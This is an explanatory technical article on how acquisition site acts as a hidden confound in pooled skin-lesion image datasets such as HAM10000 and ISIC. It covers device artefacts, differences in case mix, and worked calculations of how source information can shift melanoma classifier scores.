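# Acquisition site as a hidden confound in pooled medical image datasets

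## Dermatoscopes, skin image archives and pooled benchmarks

Medical image datasets often combine pictures from several hospitals or clinics because a single clinic rarely has enough, especially of dangerous diseases. Each acquisition site, meaning the clinic, hospital or practice where an image was taken, has its own devices, staff habits and patients. The equipment affects how the pictures look, and the mix of diseases differs between sites. A classifier, a program that assigns a diagnosis or a risk score to an image, can therefore partly predict the right answer by recognising the site. Photographs of skin lesions are a good main example because much of the public research on them uses one archive whose contributing clinics are mostly traceable.

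Suppose two clinics photograph a patient's mole in the same week, one using a camera attachment with polarised light and the other a handheld device with gel. A melanoma classifier returns a risk of 12% for the polarised image and 31% for the gel image. With a referral threshold of 20%, only the second clinic would refer the patient to a surgeon.

Those numbers are invented, but real scores do move like this. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from ordinary moles, then ran them on repeated photographs of the same lesions. In one set, from a Veterans Affairs teledermatology service, 24 of 79 lesions had pictures that fell on both sides of the decision threshold. All the pictures of a given lesion came from the same setting, so ordinary variation in angle and zoom was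 enough to change the classification. A change of clinic can also shift scores, because the network may have learned from its training images to associate one clinic's look with melanoma.

### What a dermatoscope shows

A dermatoscope is a magnifier with its own light, handheld or mounted on a camera. Handheld models magnify ten times and video models up to 140 times, according to *Magnified Dermoscopy in Skin Cancer and Infectious Skin Diseases*. A dermatoscope also reduces glare. The outermost layer of skin reflects much of the light that falls on it, which hides the pigment and blood vessels underneath.

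Clinicians remove the glare in one of two ways. With non-polarised light, they put a fluid on the skin and press the lens against it, which reduces the reflection and makes the outer layer of skin more transparent. *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* lists the usual fluids as synthetic oil, ultrasound gel, alcoholic disinfectant and water. A polarised dermatoscope has a filter that blocks the reflected light, so fluid and contact are optional.

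The two methods produce different pictures. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* recommends non-polarised light for structures near the surface, such as the tiny cysts typical of some harmless growths, and polarised light for deeper ones, such as vessels and collagen. Some devices can switch between the modes, which makes a structure visible in only one of them appear to blink. The guidelines leave the choice of light to the user, so the appearance of a mole in an archive depends partly on which device a clinic bought and which light its staff prefer.

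Dermoscopy improves the diagnostic accuracy of trained users. In *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection*, Codella, Gutman and colleagues (2017) put experts' accuracy at about 60% with the naked eye and 75–84% with dermoscopy.

A nevus is an ordinary mole, a benign growth of the skin's pigment cells. Melanoma is a malignant growth of the same cells and the deadliest skin cancer, though surgeons can cure it by simple excision if they catch it early. Basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads to other organs but destroys the tissue around it if untreated. Actinic keratoses come from sun damage and can progress to invasive squamous cell carcinoma, whereas benign keratoses, which include the so-called senile wart, are harmless. One variety of benign keratosis can look so much like melanoma that doctors often biopsy it. Datasets usually also include two smaller classes, dermatofibromas (benign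 fibrous growths) and vascular lesions.

### The ISIC archive and its challenges

In the mid-2010s, most groups working on automated diagnosis had collections that nobody else could use. The main public set, PH2, held 200 images from one Portuguese hospital, 40 of them melanomas. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) began in 2013 with the aim of building a shared archive. In the talk *From Principles to Practice*, Kurtansky, one of the archive's administrators, counted 549,575 public images, or 1,203,229 including those still under embargo. *IMA++* (2025) put the dermoscopic part at just over 120,000 public images. Most of the rest are crops from whole-body photographs. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) reports that 401,059 of these were added with a single contest in 2024.

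The contests made the archive a standard. From 2016 ISIC ran public challenges in which organisers released labelled training images, held back the diagnoses of a test set and ranked the predictions that teams sent in. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, tallied the classification sets:

| Challenge | Training images | Melanomas among them | Test images | Source of the training images |
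|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | labels give only malignant or benign | 379 | early ISIC collections |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 374 | 600 | early ISIC collections |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 1,113 | 1,512 | HAM10000 |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 4,522 | 8,238 | HAM10000, BCN20000, Sloan Kettering |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 584 | 10,982 | New York, Barcelona, Brisbane, Vienna, Sydney |

HAM10000 is itself a pooled dataset. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes images collected over 20 years from the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna and Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The Vienna department is a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, often with many moles. The Queensland practice offers primary care in a region where skin cancer is very common, and its patients typically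 have severe sun damage. Devices and image processing also differed between the two sites, and within Vienna over time.

BCN20000 comes from a single hospital, the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, which receives difficult cases from the surrounding region. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) describes 18,946 images of 5,583 lesions, taken between 2010 and 2016, with public diagnoses for 12,413 of the images. The 2019 preprint by Combalia, Codella and colleagues gave 19,424 images, a figure that is still cited. The group deliberately kept lesions that more selective datasets leave out, such as those on nails and mucous membranes, or ones too large for the dermatoscope's opening.

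HAM10000 and BCN20000 account for 22,428 of the 25,331 images in the 2019 ISIC training set. The origin of the remaining 2,903 is less clear. ISIC credits them to an "MSK Dataset", after Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, but lists the copyright holder as anonymous. *FLamby* (2022), a set of benchmarks for training one model across several hospitals without moving their data, assigned 819 of them to Sloan Kettering and left out the other 2,084 for lack of metadata. Cassidy and colleagues found the same number of images without a lesion identifier. Sloan Kettering is the largest contributor to the 2020 set, with 11,108 images.

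*FLamby* divides the ISIC 2019 images it kept into six "clients", and later work often treats these as six centres. Three of the clients contain images from the same Vienna department, taken with three different imaging systems. *Learning to Refer* (2026), which reuses the division, warns against treating the clients as six independent hospitals.

### Why researchers pooled

Images were very scarce, especially for some diagnoses. When Tschandl and colleagues inspected the archive in February 2018, 12,893 of its 13,786 dermoscopic images showed nevi or melanomas and only 33 showed basal cell carcinoma, too narrow a collection to train a classifier for everyday practice. The 2019 challenge set had 3,323 basal cell carcinomas, up from 514 in the 2018 set, and four times as many melanomas. The 2020 set is the largest of the five but has only 584 melanomas, 1.8% of its images. Of 35 well-cited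 papers that Cassidy and colleagues surveyed, 22 used more than one dataset.

Merging the yearly sets also introduces duplicates, because the sets overlap heavily. The whole 2018 training set reappears in 2019, and some images appear in the training set of one year and the test set of another. Cassidy and colleagues removed 14,310 duplicates from the training sets. Only five of the 35 papers mentioned removing any.

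Researchers also hoped that pooling would improve generalisation, the ability of a classifier to work on images unlike those it trained on. Tschandl and colleagues blamed the moderate performance of earlier systems in clinics on the gap between narrow training data and the variety of real cases. Pictures from several countries and many devices should narrow that gap, and a network trained on many devices might learn to ignore the device. This reasoning holds only if the device does not help to predict the diagnosis, a condition that the early papers did not spell out. If the device does help, training encourages the network to use information about it.

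### Training and scoring a classifier

Most skin lesion classifiers start from a neural network already trained to classify photographs. Steppan and Hanke (2021), in *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning*, used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. They replaced the final layers with a new one that has an output for each diagnosis. A softmax function then turns these outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities.

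Training then repeats a short cycle. The network receives a batch of images and gives a probability to each diagnosis. A loss function scores the result, commonly the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(correct diagnosis)

If a network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. An algorithm calculates how each of the network's weights contributed to the loss and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained their baseline networks for up to 130 epochs. They flipped images and altered their colours at random to keep the networks from memorising them, and sampled the images so that rare diagnoses came up as often as common ones.

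The formula depends only on the probability of the correct label, so any image feature that raises this probability lowers the loss, whether it is an irregular pigment pattern or the tint of a particular lamp.

Researchers usually test a network on images set aside at random from the same dataset as the training images. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) did this with the pooled 2019 images, using 18,999 for training and 6,332 for validation. Steppan and Hanke used a 90/10 split. More careful splits keep related images together, because a plain shuffle puts near-copies of training images into the test set. BCN20000, for example, has more than three images per lesion on average. For this reason, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* used cleaned versions of HAM10000 and BCN20000 in most of its experiments, with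 all of each patient's lesions on the same side of the split. But any random split of a pooled dataset, including one grouped by patient, takes its test images from the same clinics as its training images, in nearly the same proportions.

For a melanoma classifier, sensitivity is the share of melanomas that it flags, and specificity is the share of other lesions that it does not flag. Both depend on the score above which it flags a lesion, and lowering that threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. In the 2017 challenge, the best entry for melanoma had a specificity of 74.7% at a sensitivity of 82%, and 39.5% at a sensitivity of 95%. The test set held 117 melanomas and 483 other lesions, so raising sensitivity from 82% to 95% would catch about 111 melanomas rather than 96, but produce about 292 false alarms rather than 122.

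The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a classification threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased case above a random non-diseased one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same 2017 entry had a melanoma AUC of 0.874. For the 2018 challenge, the organisers instead ranked entries by balanced accuracy, which is the share of images the classifier gets right in each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses so that common ones do not dominate.

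Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) report in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* that 1,196 of the challenge's test images came from the Austrian and Australian sources of the training set, and 316 from institutions in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. Most entries did better on images from the training sources, but the winner's balanced accuracy was 0.875 on those images and 0.925 on the others. The 316 images covered seven diagnoses, so the rarer classes must have had very few cases, and the winner's gain may be partly due to luck or easier images. Still, the result counts against any claim that training on a few sites always produces a classifier that fails elsewhere.

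### Site as a confound

A confound is a variable linked to both the image and the diagnosis, which makes the two appear related for reasons other than the disease. Acquisition site is linked to the image because the clinic's dermatoscope, lighting, contact fluid and camera affect every picture it takes. It is also linked to the diagnosis because a referral centre for high-risk patients photographs different lesions from a general skin practice. As a result, a lamp's tint or a style of cropping becomes informative about melanoma, although neither has anything to do with the lesion's biology.

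A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. For example, Young and colleagues cite earlier work in which surgical ink on the skin lowered a network's specificity for melanoma, presumably because doctors tend to draw around lesions that already worry them. A confound in the dataset matters as a shortcut only if the classifier relies on it. A network trained on confounded images may still base most of its decisions on the lesion, and only tests on the network itself can show how much it does.

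A model can use the clinic to guess the diagnosis only if the images carry traces of the clinic and the clinics contribute different proportions of each diagnosis. Codella, Gutman and colleagues, who organised the 2017 ISIC challenge, listed among its limitations that devices were not equally represented across the disease categories. Later collections did not fix this. In HAM10000, 342 of the 2,259 Queensland images show melanoma, against 24 of the 3,954 from one of Vienna's imaging systems.

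## What a clinic and its dermatoscope leave in an image

An image picks up traces of its clinic at every step between the patient's skin and the file that researchers download. A site signature is any feature of an image that reveals where, or with what device, someone took it. Rulers and black corners are easy to see, while differences in noise or sharpness may be too faint for a person to notice. HAM10000 is a good case to follow from start to finish because Tschandl and colleagues described how they obtained and altered its images. Its four sub-collections came from different equipment:

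| Sub-collection | Images | Dermatoscope | Original form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, legacy | 439 | Heine Dermaphot | Colour slides from before digital cameras |
| Vienna, current database | 3,363 | DermLite FOTO, since 2005 (a few with a Heine Delta 20) | Digital files in a central database |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 3,954 | MoleMax HD, since 2015 | Files of 1872×1053 pixels in the device's own system |
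| Queensland | 2,259 | DermLite Fluid or DermLite DL3, 2008–2017 | Pictures in PowerPoint presentations |

### Optics and light

HAM10000 mixes polarised and non-polarised images. Rosendahl took all the Queensland pictures, using either the non-polarised DermLite Fluid or the DL3. Later processing cannot restore structures that the light did not show.

Sites differ more sharply in some other pooled collections. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* analysed images from New York and Barcelona. The New York clinicians used a non-polarised EpiFlash dermatoscope with alcohol on a Nikon D80 camera, and those in Barcelona used a DermLite Foto. Any difference between the two devices' images therefore also separates the New York images from the Barcelona ones.

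Dark corners, the best-known mark of a dermatoscope, appear because the lens is round and the picture is rectangular. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) attributes their presence and size mainly to the dermatoscope's calibration, the camera's zoom and later cropping. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) calls the dark ring a hidden site label because its shape differs between devices and therefore between clinics. The paper states this as background to a method for replacing the skin around a lesion.

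Counts of visible marks support the idea. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, labelled seven kinds of mark in 20,211 images from PH2, the ISIC 2019 set and Derm7pt, a collection drawn from a teaching atlas. Two automatic methods labelled each image, and a computer vision researcher and a dermatologist settled the cases where the methods disagreed. Three of the marks were common in all or most of the collections, but at very different rates:

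| Share of images with the mark | PH2 | ISIC 2019 | Derm7pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 92.0% | 32.7% | 1.7% |
| Gel bubbles | 34.0% | 37.2% | 76.2% |
| Hair | 37.5% | 56.8% | 64.8% |

A program that assigned every image with dark corners to PH2 and every image without them to Derm7pt would be right for 92.0% of the PH2 images and 98.3% of the Derm7pt images, without using anything about the lesion. The comparison is between collections, and the ISIC figure averages over several clinics. The labels record only whether a mark is present, so a faint shadow in one corner counts the same as a wide black ring.

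Still, dark corners are an imperfect sign of the device. Doctors set the zoom on the camera, so two doctors with the same dermatoscope can produce different corners. Pewton and colleagues found dark corners with some expensive dermatoscopes and not with some cheap ones, so price does not reliably predict them either. If a lesion is very large, the doctor cannot zoom in far enough with any device to remove the corners without cutting off part of the lesion, so dark corners can also indicate the lesion's size.

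### Fluid, cameras and bedside habits

Contact fluid leaves bubbles and sometimes a bright ring near the edge of the picture. Rosendahl used a hand-wash gel with 70% ethanol, or ultrasound gel. For *DERM12345* (2024), another multi-source collection, clinicians pressed a polarised dermatoscope against the skin and added gel only when needed, for example on scaly lesions. Such differences may explain why bubbles are twice as common in Derm7pt as in the other two collections. Bubbles are harder to label than dark corners. The two annotators of *DermArtifactDB* sometimes confused them with small bright cysts inside the lesion, and a network could do the same.

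The camera also affects an image's colour and resolution. *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification* (2023) lists four set-ups across its clinics, which all paired a Heine dermatoscope with an iPhone but involved three models of each. The ISIC archive is far more varied. According to Pewton and colleagues, it includes slide scans and video stills, and the lenses range from 10 to 30 mm in diameter. Some lenses are plastic and others glass, and some are scratched or dirty. A scratch could mark every picture from one device, distinguishing them from pictures taken at another clinic with the same model.

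Staff then add objects to the scene. Doctors place rulers beside lesions to record their size, and they tend to measure the lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee point out. Rulers appear in 20.3% of the ISIC 2019 images that Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled, and in none of the PH2 images. Some clinics mark the skin with ink, and others use coloured stickers. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* reports that several thousand nevus images in the ISIC archive contain large coloured disks near the lesion, and that the researchers' early networks learned to use the disks as cues.

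Framing also varies. The *DERM12345* clinicians centred each lesion and kept a small margin of healthy skin around it. The Barcelona hospital that supplied the BCN20000 images used several dermoscopic attachments on three cameras, and its images of oversized lesions cannot show a full margin.

Patients' skin can reveal the site even when the equipment is identical. The sun-damaged skin around the Queensland lesions often shows many sun spots and widened blood vessels. Tschandl and colleagues left these features and hairs in the images because doctors see them in practice.

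### How the HAM10000 curators processed the images

The curators' main aim was a tidy set of images in a common format. Each source needed different work:

- **Slides.** They scanned the Vienna slides on a Nikon film scanner with automatic dust and scratch removal and saved them as high-quality JPEG files. They then cropped each scan by hand to 800×600 pixels, with the lesion in the centre, and adjusted its contrast and colour.
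- **MoleMax images.** These had pixels that were not square. The curators cropped them to 800×600, centred the lesion where necessary and converted the pixels to squares.
- **Queensland images.** A program extracted the pictures from 122 PowerPoint files. A neural network then helped to separate dermoscopic images from close-ups and wider views of the body, and the curators removed its remaining errors by hand.

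In a final manual review of all four sub-collections, the curators discarded images that were out of focus, had obstructing gel bubbles or showed jewellery, clothing or tattoos. They also left out lesions without pigment and those on the eyes, under the nails or on mucous membranes. An expert dermatologist corrected the histograms of images that were underexposed or had a visible yellow or green tint, redistributing the brightness values in each colour.

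To check the effect of the corrections, Tschandl and colleagues estimated the colour of the light in every image under the grey-world assumption, which is that the colours in a scene average out to grey, so any overall tint comes from the lamp. The yellow and green tints had shifted towards blue and red afterwards. But the average colour of a skin photograph also depends on the skin and the lesion, so the method cannot fully separate their colour from the lamp's. The dermatologist corrected the images for human viewers and left those without an obvious problem alone, so smaller differences in colour between devices probably remain.

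Other traces could survive. Converting the MoleMax pixels to squares meant calculating new values from neighbouring ones, which slightly blurs an image, and the other three sub-collections did not need this step. Film grain and the scanner's dust removal could mark the slides. Presentation software can recompress pictures when a user saves a file, and Tschandl and colleagues do not report whether this happened to the Queensland images. They also do not report testing for any of these plausible signatures. The curators did remove two potential clues to the source within HAM10000, the size and the shape of the image.

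### Image dimensions as a site label

Image size remains a strong clue to an image's origin in the larger ISIC sets. For *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) asked ISIC which clinics its images came from, and ISIC told them that an image's dimensions were linked to its origin. They found that 98% of the 35,574 images in the combined 2017 and 2020 challenge sets fell into eight size categories. They treated each category as a separate instrument and trained networks to discard that information.

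According to *Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train* (2021), the HAM10000 images in the 2019 training set measure 600×450 pixels and the BCN20000 images 1024×1024, while those from Sloan Kettering vary. A program could therefore identify every HAM10000 and BCN20000 image, nearly nine in ten of the set, from its dimensions alone, unless some Sloan Kettering images share those dimensions.

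Networks usually receive images resized to a standard shape, without the original dimensions as numbers. But resizing can leave visible or measurable differences that depend on those dimensions. Squeezing a 600×450 image into a square makes everything in it a quarter narrower relative to its height, so a round mole becomes an oval. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* reports that such distortions appeared and that the images were therefore cropped by hand to a roughly square shape.

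Cropping to a square avoids the distortion but leaves a difference in sharpness and noise. If a researcher takes the central square of each image and shrinks it to 256×256 pixels by averaging, each new pixel combines about three original pixels from a HAM10000 image and 16 from a BCN20000 image. Averaging more pixels removes more random noise, so the BCN20000 images would lose more noise.

Image size is less reliable for identifying the instrument. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm on Lesions* used images from one Swedish hospital, most of them taken with the same phone and dermatoscope model, yet their dimensions ranged from 1600×1200 to 4416×3312. In the Barcelona images that the New York comparison used, size depended partly on the size of the lesion. Conversely, HAM10000 contains images from at least four devices that all have the same size. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei warn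 against using size as a universal proxy and recommend recording the instrument model with each image.

### Marks too faint to see

A person can spot a ruler or a dark ring and then crop it out or label it. Differences in noise and smoothing are harder to deal with because they may go unnoticed. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, tested whether networks use such differences. They took chest X-rays and CT scans and slightly smoothed some of them, as manufacturers do to reduce noise, or added a little noise. The changes were invisible or barely visible to a person.

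The researchers smoothed a varying share of the training images that showed a lung mass, but in testing they smoothed only images without a mass. As the share of smoothed training images rose, the AUC on CT scans for networks pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.70 to 0.01. At 0.01, the networks ranked almost every healthy image above every diseased one, so they had learned to detect smoothing instead of disease. Networks pretrained on medical images fell less, from 0.83 to 0.60. The researchers created the link between smoothing and disease, and real equipment rarely differs so neatly, but the experiment shows that an invisible change can dominate a classifier's output.

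### Device fingerprints in photoacoustic imaging

In dermoscopy, the device usually changes along with the staff and patients, so its effect is hard to isolate. Photoacoustic imaging offers a cleaner comparison. A photoacoustic device sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four devices of the same model. The patient images came from two of these devices, which the vascular surgery department of one German hospital had used to scan the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease.

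The first device had four broken sensors out of 256 and produced ring-shaped noise. On the second device, every eighth sensor recorded signals slightly too early, and skin appeared about 1.6 mm deeper in the images. Bender and colleagues think the depth difference may come from differences in how staff filled the fluid-backed membrane at the tip of the probe.

They corrected the images for the faults and the difference in depth. This reduced a statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the device, where 0 means no dependence, from 0.440 to 0.189. The same measure for the disease was only about 0.04 both before and after. Networks trained on the corrected images to identify the device still reached an AUC of 1.0. Even with patches of 3×3 mm, about 1% of the image, the AUC was 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. The device's signature was therefore spread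 throughout the image, and cropping out the visible faults would not have removed it. The second device was a newer version of the model, so some of the difference may come from the design and not from the individual machine.

Bender and colleagues also trained networks to detect the disease, using 96 images. In one training set, three quarters of the images from one device showed healthy people and three quarters of those from the other showed patients. Networks trained on this set had an AUC of 0.82 on test images with the same imbalance, 0.68 on balanced test images and 0.52 when the imbalance was reversed. Networks trained on balanced images scored 0.76 or 0.77 on all three test sets. The device was just as recognisable in the balanced images but no longer helped to predict the disease.

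### Can a network name the dermatoscope?

No published study appears to report how accurately a network can identify the dermatoscope or the clinic from a dermoscopic image. The HAM10000 paper reports 98.68% accuracy for its sorting network, but that network had the much easier task of distinguishing dermoscopic images from close-ups and wider views.

The nearest evidence comes from *FLamby*, which divides the ISIC 2019 images by imaging system. *FLamby* passed the raw images through a network trained on ImageNet and plotted its internal features in two dimensions, with similar images close together. Some of the six systems formed separate clusters and others overlapped, so a network that had never trained on skin images could already separate some of the sources. The plot does not measure how accurately it could do so, and the clusters may partly reflect the lesions, since the systems contributed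 different mixes of diagnoses.

A fair test of whether a classifier can identify an image's source would hold the diagnoses constant. Researchers have identified hospitals from crops of X-rays and contributing sites from tissue slides. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested blood cell images from four scanners, with equal numbers of each cell type per scanner. Simple classifiers trained on the foundation models' features identified the scanner at least as well as the cell type. Researchers could run a similar test on HAM10000 using only nevi, because each of its four sub-collections has at least 350.

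## How differences in case mix make the site predict the diagnosis

Clinics also differ in their case mix, the proportions of diagnoses and patient types among the images they contribute. In HAM10000, the widest gap lies between two collections from the same hospital department. Tschandl and colleagues counted the diagnoses in each sub-collection:

| Sub-collection | Images | Nevi | Melanomas | Basal cell carcinomas | Actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease | Melanoma share | Confirmed by pathology |
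|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, legacy | 439 | 350 | 67 | 5 | 0 | 15.3% | 100% |
| Vienna, current database | 3,363 | 1,832 | 680 | 211 | 32 | 20.2% | 77.1% |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 3,954 | 3,720 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Queensland | 2,259 | 803 | 342 | 296 | 295 | 15.1% | 100% |

Bowen's disease is a squamous cell carcinoma still confined to the outer layer of the skin. The remaining images show benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. The figures are counts of images, and one lesion can appear in several. Vienna's current database includes sets of three pictures of the same lesion at different magnifications, and second pictures of some melanomas from the MoleMax system.

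Melanoma makes up a fairly similar share of the images from a primary care practice in Queensland and those in the current database of a referral centre in Vienna, although these two sites might be expected to differ most. In the MoleMax images, which come from the same Vienna department, the share is about thirty times lower than in the current database. Most of that gap comes from why doctors took the pictures and the rules curators used to choose them.

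### Why doctors photographed each lesion

The curators included a Queensland image only if it had a pathology report, so every lesion in that collection had gone to a pathologist, usually because it worried a doctor or a patient. The 15.1% is the melanoma share among pigmented lesions that someone decided to remove or sample, which makes it a poor estimate of how common melanoma is among all the moles on Rosendahl's patients.

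The MoleMax images come from the Vienna department's follow-up programme, in which patients return every 6 to 12 months and dermatologists compare the new pictures with the old ones. The doctors mostly monitor nevi that look atypical, plus a few inconspicuous ones chosen at random. Lesions that look clearly malignant do not belong in such a programme. In *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn against delaying a biopsy for monitoring when a lesion already warrants one. The programme therefore collects thousands of pictures of moles that doctors decided to leave in place.

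The legacy slides had a third purpose, teaching and archiving. Vienna's current database also contains images that doctors took for teaching, showing typical harmless lesions that needed neither biopsy nor follow-up.

Differences in patients' sun exposure also affect the case mix. Actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease make up 13.1% of the Queensland images, 1.0% of Vienna's current database and none of the other two collections. Age matters too, since patients with at least one melanoma in the 2020 ISIC training set were 57.7 years old on average and the others 49.6 (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020, *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas*). A clinic with older patients is likely to contribute more melanomas and more sun-damaged skin.

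The 2020 set includes lesions photographed for an even wider range of reasons. The New York team searched its database for patients with several photographed lesions and a melanoma confirmed by biopsy. The Brisbane images came from three research studies. One recruited people from the electoral roll, and another included patients under treatment for advanced melanoma. In Sydney, doctors photographed lesions that concerned them or the patient, as well as every lesion due for surgery. Rotemberg and colleagues advise caution when applying algorithms trained on images from such referral centres to the wider population.

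### How they confirmed the diagnosis

Tschandl and colleagues accepted four kinds of evidence for a diagnosis. The strongest was a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue. They also accepted a diagnosis of nevus if the lesion had not changed over three follow-up visits or 1.5 years. Two of them could label a typical benign lesion by sight if they independently reached the same diagnosis. Confocal microscopy, which shows living skin at nearly the resolution of single cells, confirmed some diagnoses of benign keratosis on the face.

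In HAM10000, only pathology could produce a melanoma label, so the 47% of images without a tissue diagnosis are all labeled benign. If anything in an image shows that the lesion was under follow-up, it also shows that the label is almost certainly benign.

The share of melanomas in the MoleMax collection depends heavily on the inclusion rule. Pathologists confirmed 1.2% of its images, or about 47, including all 24 melanomas. About half of its images of removed lesions therefore show melanoma, compared with 26% in Vienna's current database and 15% in Queensland. Keeping only images with a pathology report would move MoleMax from the lowest melanoma share to the highest, even with the same patients, doctors and camera.

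The 2020 ISIC set has the same structure on a larger scale. Pathologists confirmed all its melanomas, but only 1,424 of its 32,542 benign images show biopsied lesions. The contributing clinics also required different lengths of follow-up before calling a mole benign: more than 1.5 years in Barcelona, more than one year in Vienna and at least six months in Sydney.

### A baseline that sees no lesion

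The counts are enough to calculate how well a predictor could do using only the recorded origin of each image. This source-only baseline gives every image a score equal to the melanoma share of its sub-collection, which is 20.2% for Vienna's current database, 15.3% for the legacy slides, 15.1% for Queensland and 0.6% for MoleMax.

The AUC comes from comparing each melanoma with each non-melanoma image. HAM10000 has 1,113 melanomas and 8,902 other images, or about 9.9 million pairs. The melanoma comes from a higher-ranked source in 60.2% of pairs, the same source in 26.2% and a lower-ranked source in 13.6%. Pairs from the same source count as half, so the AUC is 0.602 + 0.262/2, or 0.73.

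Nearly all of this comes from the distinction between MoleMax images and the rest. A rule that flagged every image except those from MoleMax would catch 98% of the melanomas and correctly pass over 44% of the non-melanoma images, for an AUC of 0.71. A network would only need to recognise this one imaging system to benefit from the differences between sources, without telling all four apart.

The same method gives an AUC of 0.78 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.87 for actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease, because these diagnoses are even more concentrated in Queensland. For separating only melanomas from nevi, the source-only AUC is 0.78.

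Plain accuracy would not reveal this site effect. Nevi are the most common diagnosis in all four sub-collections, so a baseline that picks one diagnosis per image from the source alone would always answer "nevus" and be right 67.0% of the time. Knowing the source would not improve accuracy, even though the probability of melanoma varies more than thirtyfold between sources.

An AUC of 0.73 is well below what trained networks reach, so the baseline does not explain their performance. The baseline measures how much a network could gain by recognising the source, and this gain comes entirely from pairs of images from different sources.

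### The rule a well-fitted classifier follows

Bayes' rule shows how a classifier would combine the lesion with the source. The odds of melanoma are the probability that a lesion is a melanoma divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio says how much more often a lesion with a given appearance occurs among melanomas than among other lesions. For an image from a given source, Bayes' rule gives:

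P(melanoma | appearance, source) = P(appearance | melanoma, source) × P(melanoma | source) / P(appearance | source)

The same equation holds with "not melanoma" in place of "melanoma". Dividing one by the other cancels the last term, which leaves:

odds after seeing the lesion = likelihood ratio of the lesion × odds at the source

Among training images that a network cannot tell apart, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability of melanoma equals the actual share of melanomas. If the images show where they came from, training therefore pushes the network to use the share of melanomas at each image's source in its prediction.

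Suppose that the likelihood ratio of a given lesion is the same at every source. Its probability of melanoma then depends on the source as follows:

| Source | Odds at the source | Lesion with likelihood ratio 2 | Lesion with likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, legacy | 0.180 | 26% | 64% | 1.4 |
| Vienna, current database | 0.253 | 34% | 72% | 1.0 |
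| Vienna, MoleMax | 0.006 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 41 |
| Queensland | 0.178 | 26% | 64% | 1.4 |

A mildly suspicious lesion, with features twice as common in melanomas as in other lesions, gets a melanoma probability of 1.2% as a MoleMax image and 34% as an image from Vienna's current database. With a referral threshold of 20%, a lesion from the current database would be referred even without suspicious features, whereas a MoleMax lesion would need features 41 times as common in melanomas as in other lesions.

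Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the network's score becomes the evidence from the lesion plus a fixed amount for the source. The final layer of a neural network computes this kind of sum. Moving an image from the MoleMax collection to the current database adds 3.7 to the log odds, whatever the lesion looks like.

A network can use differences between sources even when it is uncertain which source an image came from. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the prediction for an image as an average of group-specific predictions, each weighted by the probability that the image belongs to that group. They mainly consider patient groups defined by sex, age or race, but the algebra is the same for sources. If the mildly suspicious lesion appeared in a picture that was equally likely to have come from MoleMax or the current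 database, the predicted probability would be the average of 1.2% and 34%, about 18%. If images revealed nothing about their source, the weights would be the same for every image, and the network could not use the differences between sources.

Balanced sampling of the diagnoses, as in the BCN20000 baselines, does not remove the effect of the source. Sampling melanomas and other lesions equally often multiplies the odds of melanoma at every source by the same factor, 8.0 in HAM10000, so the odds ratio between the current database and MoleMax stays at 41.5. The mildly suspicious lesion would then score 80% as a current-database image and 9% as a MoleMax image. Only reweighting by source and diagnosis together can change that ratio.

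### Where equal likelihood ratios fail

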